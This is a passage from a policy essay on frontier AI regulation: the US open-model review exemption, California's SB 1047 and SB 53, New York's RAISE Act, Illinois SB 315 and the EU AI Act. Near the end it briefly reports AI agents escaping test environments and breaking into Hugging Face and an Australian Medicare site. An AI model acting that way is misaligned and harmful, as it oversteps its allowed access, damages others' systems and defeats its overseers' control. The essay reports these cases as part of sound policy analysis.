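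In August 2026, the administration told leading companies how it would carry out the voluntary reviews under Trump's June order. Only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities would go to the government for testing before release, and open models from American companies would be exempt, according to Ramkumar (2026) in the Wall Street Journal report *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) also reported the exemption in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*.

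One can defend this policy in terms of marginal risk, since a second test might reveal little if an open model only matches a closed one that the government has already tested. But the closed model went on sale with safeguards and monitoring that the open one would lack. Open models trail closed ones by four to seven months in hacking ability, so an open model could soon reach the level at which officials had wanted to examine a closed one. Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, reported that exempt models might face review later if their abilities jumped (*白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型*, 2026), though by then the weights could already be public.

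The evidence the administration used is also unclear. Hess (2026) reported in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that the White House had no plans to publish the framework. The reported test for inclusion concerns hacking, so the biological studies probably had little influence on the exemptions.

Official support for open models was partial. Stan (2026) pointed out in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* that the White House left open-weight AI off its list that month of 15 technologies critical to national security. Mozilla wrote in September that Washington had "debated a ban and declined it". Dille (2026) reported in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* that the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, was still urging lawmakers on 2 December to preserve access to open models.

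Any American restriction would also have limited reach because, as Hedlin notes, most of the strongest open models are Chinese. If the United States blocked a domestic release while a similar Chinese model remained available, an attacker could download that instead. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help, but only at the right points in the supply chain.

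## California's SB 1047 and the laws that followed

While the US government relied on voluntary reviews of new models, several states tried to make some of the 2023 practices compulsory. The first serious attempt was California's Senate Bill 1047, which state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. Wiener called it a "commonsense measure" to codify commitments that large AI companies had already made, according to ASIS International's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*, but several of those companies opposed it. The Assembly passed the bill 48 to 16 and the Senate 30 to 9, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

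### What the bill required

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models whose training used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and cost more than $100 million in computing. Starting in 2027, a state agency could have changed the operations threshold, but the dollar threshold would have changed only with inflation. The bill would not have covered a start-up that trained its own model for $20 million, no matter how cheap computing became.

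The bill aimed to prevent "critical harms", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, or from a model acting with little human oversight in ways that would be serious crimes if a person did them. The bill applied a version of the marginal risk test by excluding harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

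Developers of covered models would have had to:

- write a safety plan before training, publish a redacted copy and follow it
- be able to shut the model down promptly
- test it for critical harms before releasing it or using it for anything beyond training and evaluation
- hold it back if the risk of critical harm was unreasonable
- hire an outside auditor every year from 2026
- report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours
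- let employees, contractors and unpaid advisers report dangers without retaliation.

SB 1047 would have required developers to send the attorney general a statement of compliance within 30 days after first releasing a model, but they would not have needed a licence or approval to release it.

The attorney general could have sued a developer that failed to take reasonable care. Fines would have applied only if a violation caused death, injury, theft or damage to property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum fine would have been 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30% for later violations. Courts could also have awarded damages, and a developer could not have used its terms of service to pass the liability on to customers.

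Under SB 1047, a court deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care could have compared the developer's safety plan with those of companies that had similarly powerful models. The bill would also have required developers to consider industry best practices. Schuett and colleagues had described in 2023 how voluntary practices could become law in this way, and SB 1047 nearly made that happen within 16 months.

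### Amendments for open models

The versions in LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) help show that legislators amended the bill at least nine times between March and August. Several changes addressed complaints from open-source developers, who feared having to shut down copies of their models on other people's computers. In the final text, a full shutdown covered only training, models "controlled by a developer" and modified versions that the developer also controlled.

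Under the bill's rule for modified models, anyone who spent more than $10 million retraining a covered model, using at least 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, became the developer of a new covered model and took on a developer's duties. A university that spent $50,000 adapting an open model did not take on those duties. The original developer still had to take reasonable care that its model and the bill's "covered model derivatives" did not pose an unreasonable risk.

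SB 1047's definition of a derivative included retrained copies only if the retraining cost more than $10 million. Read literally, it left out a copy like the "Spicy" version of Llama 2, whose safeguards cost about $200 to remove. This omission was probably a drafting mistake, because the bill also required developers to test for the risks of later modification, including the removal of safeguards.

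Open-source developers also gained a seat on the proposed Board of Frontier Models, which would have approved changes to the thresholds. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* reports that legislators gave oversight to this nine-member board before a committee vote. Other seats were for the AI industry, academics and experts in weapons, cybersecurity and AI safety. The bill reserved no seat for civil rights groups, unions or consumers, though legislators could have chosen them for the two seats without a specified background.

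The amendments removed duties that an open developer could not perform, but they did not resolve the conflict over dangerous models. If tests had shown that a model could give expert help with a biological weapon once someone removed its safeguards, a company could still have offered it through its own servers, with filters and monitoring. Publishing the weights would probably have been illegal, because users could have removed any safeguard. Supporters of the bill wanted that result, but many open-source advocates did not accept it.

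### Who stood where

By August 2024 the bill had divided the AI industry, academic researchers and the Democratic Party.

| Group | Position in 2024 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Opposed; wanted the federal government to regulate frontier models |
| Meta | Opposed; argued that liability would discourage open release |
| Google | Opposed |
| Anthropic | Asked for amendments in July; in August thought the benefits probably outweighed the costs |
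| Elon Musk, owner of xAI | Supported |
| Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, which invest in start-ups | Opposed |
| Mozilla, EleutherAI and Hugging Face | Raised concerns about open-source development in a joint letter |
| Academic researchers | Divided: Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell in favour; Fei-Fei Li and Andrew Ng against |
| SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union | Supported |
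| Center for AI Safety | Supported, through its campaigning arm |
| California Chamber of Commerce | Opposed |

More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies signed a letter supporting SB 1047, including some from companies that opposed the bill. Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress came out against it.

Support for SB 1047 extended beyond people worried about extinction. Its sponsors, who jointly issued *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and two organisations with other concerns, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. Encode Justice, a youth group, began by campaigning against software that helps decide who stays in jail before trial. The full title of Economic Security California Action's *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming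 Public Support* (2024) also presents the bill as "Accountability of Big Tech". The bill would have required plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. This proposal addressed the concentration of computing power that Widder, West and Whittaker had criticised.

Some critics objected to rules that had already changed. Li, a Stanford computer scientist, wrote in August that the shutdown duty would hurt open-source developers, though an amendment had by then limited it to models under the developer's control. Her wider worry still applied. If the bill made Meta more cautious about publishing its best models, universities and start-ups that used them would lose out, even though the bill placed no duties on them. This risk also helps explain why investors in exempt companies opposed the bill.

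### What the companies' opposition implies

OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, and Gluck (2024), in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, described the resistance from Silicon Valley as staunch. This seems to conflict with the theory that the largest companies wanted strict rules to keep out competitors, since the bill would have imposed such rules in the state where many of them are based. OpenAI's position is the hardest to reconcile with the theory, because Altman had asked Congress for a licensing agency the year before and SB 1047 demanded less than a licence. The company could say that it had always meant federal law, but asking for rules that Congress may never pass carries little risk for a company.

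SB 1047 was an imperfect test of the theory that leading AI companies wanted regulation to protect them from competition. The bill exempted most of their smaller rivals, so it would have raised the leaders' costs while giving them little such protection. A company could have opposed it and still welcomed a licence requirement that applied to everyone. The companies' opposition is better evidence that they didn't want binding duties on themselves, which is what the ethics researchers meant by regulatory capture.

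Anthropic's role is more ambiguous. In August, Wiener accepted several of its requests, dropping a proposed new state agency and limiting the attorney general's power to penalise a company before any harm occurred. The company then gave the bill cautious support. Anthropic's influence weakened the bill and perhaps also made it more likely to pass. Anthropic already had a published safety policy, so it would have had less to change under the bill than a competitor without one.

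### The governor's reasons

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom accepted that California should act before a catastrophe but objected to how the bill chose which models to regulate. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove equally dangerous. He also criticised the bill for applying regardless of whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. He wanted rules based on evidence about what AI systems could do.

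The complaint about settings resembles the sociotechnical objection. The same model can draft birthday invitations or decide who gets a loan, and the danger depends partly on the use. Howard had made a related argument in June, in an essay that used SB 1047 as its main example. He urged legislators to regulate deployment instead of release. But in his message the governor argued against strict standards for harmless uses and did not propose protections for loan applicants. His reasoning also doesn't address Shevlane and colleagues' point that a capable enough model can be dangerous even in an ordinary office tool.

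Newsom's argument about small models runs against the interests of most open-source advocates, because a law based on it would cover more developers, including many with little money for compliance. His veto message mentions neither open-source AI nor regulatory capture. His concern for innovation was closer to the position of business groups such as CalChamber (2024), which thanked him and said the bill would have stifled AI innovation.

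US Representative Zoe Lofgren complained more directly, in a letter to Wiener, that the bill concentrated on hypothetical existential risks and largely ignored misinformation, discrimination, deepfakes and lost jobs. Newsom had signed laws on some of these problems earlier in September, covering election deepfakes and the unauthorised use of AI to imitate performers, as ABC News' *California governor vetoes bill to create first-in-nation AI safety measures* reports. The fight over SB 1047 took a great deal of legislators' time but did not prevent these laws.

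### California's second attempt

Newsom asked a group of experts, co-led by Li, to advise on new rules. They published their report in June 2025, and on 29 September, a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, another bill by Wiener. It has been in force since 1 January 2026.

*SB 53* (GovBuddy, 2025) keeps the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations but replaces the $100 million training cost with a test of company size. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Such a company must publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarise its risk assessments when it releases a model. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of models. The legislature found that leading developers had already made such frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all of them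 reported consistently.

Smaller companies that train frontier models have lighter duties. They must publish basic information about each new model, report critical incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The law's civil penalty applies only to large developers, so the well-funded challenger in the earlier example of fixed costs, with $200 million in revenue, would have these lighter duties and could not be fined under that provision.

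SB 53 dropped most of the provisions the companies had fought. It does not require developers to be able to shut down their models or to undergo audits, and it does not ban the release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Under SB 1047, a first violation involving a model that cost $1 billion to train could have brought a fine of $100 million.

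The law treats publishing weights as one way to deploy a model, so open developers have the same reporting duties as closed ones and can meet all of them. The security rules refer to "unreleased model weights", so developers don't have to protect files that anyone can download. Someone who adapts an open model becomes a frontier developer only if they use enough computing to pass the threshold.

SB 53 also improves on how SB 1047 handled marginal risk. The earlier bill excluded harm from information available from any source other than a covered model, so answers from a slightly smaller open model could have counted as existing information. SB 53 excludes information only if it is publicly available from a source "other than a foundation model". The baseline for each new model is therefore books, websites and other human sources, and it doesn't rise whenever another company publishes a model.

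### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed a stronger bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. The New York State Senate's version, *S. 6953-A*, covered companies that had spent more than $100 million on training frontier models, whatever their revenue. It also dealt with distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the answers of a larger one. The legislature's version would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but negotiators removed this rule, according to the encyclopedia article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*.

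Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto New York's RAISE Act or replace its whole text with California's law (MultiState, *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, 2026). She signed it in December 2025 in return for a promise of amendments, and signed the final version on 27 March 2026 (Davis Polk, *New York joins California*, 2026). The amendments cut the maximum fines to a tenth of what legislators had first approved, leaving $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

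These drafts are some of the best evidence on regulatory capture in this field, because they show the rule before and after the lobbying. In *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, Andrews attributes the changes to pressure from the technology industry. A critic would still have to show that the changes left the public worse off. Hochul could reply that matching rules in two large states are easier to follow and enforce.

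New York kept some rules of its own. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, developers must report a critical incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A large developer may not develop or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the regulator's costs. This is the closest any of the state laws comes to requiring a licence, but the statement covers ownership, addresses and contacts, and the regulator does not judge whether the model is safe.

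New York's RAISE Act exempts universities in the state when they do academic research. In her signing memo, reproduced in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), Governor Hochul wrote that if an unaffiliated person has modified an open model, the developer's incident report can explain the limits of what the developer knows. Unlike California's law, the RAISE Act doesn't protect whistleblowers, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* points out.

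Illinois went further with SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, it combines California's whistleblower protections with New York's 72-hour deadline and disclosure statement, and is the first state law on frontier models to require outside audits. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and payment may not depend on the audit's result. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report.

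Nearly all respondents in the GovAI survey supported third-party audits, but the audits in Illinois are narrower than many of them may have imagined. The auditor checks whether a company has complied with the law, which includes following the company's own safety framework. A company could set a high threshold for danger, stay below it and pass. The audit should still catch a company that promises tests but doesn't run them.

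As of early December 2026, both laws were due to take effect on 1 January 2027, though Illinois would not require frameworks or audits until 2028. New York had opened its register for large developers by November, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). A White House order of December 2025 aimed to curb state AI laws, and Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) warned that the Justice Department might challenge the RAISE Act. Federal legislation could override all three laws, and the draft that Anthropic circulated in October would have overridden some state rules.

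### The European rules

The EU's AI Act covers far more models. As a guide, the European Commission's *General FAQ* treats a model as general-purpose if its training used more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations and it can generate language, images or video. Above 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the American threshold, the Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, protect it against theft, reduce serious risks and report incidents. The developer doesn't need permission to release the model.

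Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires all developers of general-purpose models to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. They must also keep technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. The Act has no exemption based on revenue, but a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Even then, it must document only its own changes.

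Open models are exempt from the documentation duties if they are free of charge and their licence allows anyone to use, modify and distribute them. The copyright and training-data duties still apply because, according to the Act's preamble (reproduced in part by the law firm Mishcon de Reya), publishing a model does not necessarily reveal much about the data behind it. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

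Meta published the weights of its largest Llama 3.1 model in July 2024, after training it with about 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. That is below the threshold in all three state laws but above the European one, so publishing the weights would not exempt the model from the European systemic-risk duties. It has until August 2027 to comply because it is an older model.

Some open-source specialists found the exemption disappointing. inno3's *Open source and AI* calls it largely formal because important duties remain, and warns of "open washing", in which companies call a model open while restricting its use. Addressing both criticisms would mean broadening the exemption, which would help open developers, while also defining openness more strictly, which would exclude some of the best-known models.

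Developers can show that they comply with the Act by following a code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025. Experts drafted the code with companies and civil society groups, and it has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reports that Meta refused to sign. Meta still has to obey the Act.

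The duties began in August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had escaped from test environments. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026).

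### What the laws added

| Law | Status, December 2026 | Licence | Smaller developers | Open models | Topics often missing in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Vetoed | No | Exempt if training cost $100 million or less | Covered, but no shutdown of copies outside the developer's control | Whistleblowers |
| SB 53 | In force | No | Lighter duties up to $500 million in revenue | Same duties as closed models | Whistleblowers |
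| RAISE Act | Starts January 2027 | No, but large developers must register | As in California; academic research exempt | Same duties as closed models | None |
| SB 315 | Starts January 2027; audits from 2028 | No, but large developers must register | As in California | Same duties as closed models | Whistleblowers |
| EU AI Act | In force, with fines since August 2026 | No, but developers must notify the Commission of the largest models | No exemption by revenue | Partly exempt below the systemic-risk level | Copyright, energy use, whistleblowers |

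None of the four 2023 documents compared earlier included whistleblower protection, so the state laws add something new. But SB 53 and the Illinois law mainly protect staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, a much narrower group than SB 1047 would have protected. Other workers, such as an engineer on another team or a contractor who labels violent text, would have to rely on general employment law.

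The European rules fill more of the gaps. They cover copyright, for which only the G7 code had a specific practice in 2023. They also require developers to include a model's energy consumption in its technical documentation. Regulators can ask for that figure, but developers don't have to publish it, and developers of exempt open models don't have to document it. None of the laws sets pay or working conditions for the people who label data.

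### "Safety" defined by catastrophe

In September 2024, while SB 1047 awaited the governor's decision, *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) compared the bill with the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. The Blueprint counted discrimination and other everyday harms as safety problems, while SB 1047 mostly addressed mass casualties and enormous financial losses. A model could therefore be safe under one and unsafe under the other. Wang thought that talk of a threat to all humanity hid the question of whose safety a law protects, and wanted more public participation and stronger employment laws.

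The criticism applies at least as well to the later state laws. All three define catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a model that helps with a weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. The threshold of 50 casualties is far lower than the tens of thousands of deaths in "Model evaluation for extreme risks", but a scheme like Robodebt would fall outside the definition because it harmed people one at a time through official decisions.

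SB 53's definition of a critical incident is narrow even for people who worry mainly about dangerous capabilities. It covers a loss of control only if someone is killed or injured. The OpenAI agents' break-ins at Hugging Face and the Australian Medicare site apparently injured nobody, so they probably would not have counted. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours if a model's autonomous behaviour demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The break-ins might have met that standard, though a company could have disputed it.

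Europe defined the subject more broadly. The European Commission counts risks to fundamental rights among systemic risks, though the code of practice gives them less weight. When a March 2025 draft made assessing many of these risks optional, CDT Europe and other rights groups protested. The final code requires developers of the largest models to always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination is not on that list, but developers must also consider whether a model poses other systemic risks, including to fundamental rights.

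A law on frontier models can reasonably be narrow if other laws cover AI's other harms, but California's record on those is mixed. In October 2025, two weeks after signing SB 53, Newsom signed a law that requires companion chatbots to have procedures for users who express thoughts of suicide. On the same day he vetoed SB 7, which would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers. He objected that the bill would burden businesses that used even harmless tools, so the veto is poor evidence that concern about catastrophe had displaced the issue. Still, SB 53 protects engineers who warn of a catastrophe, while the veto denied workers the protection that unions had sought against dismissal by an algorithm.
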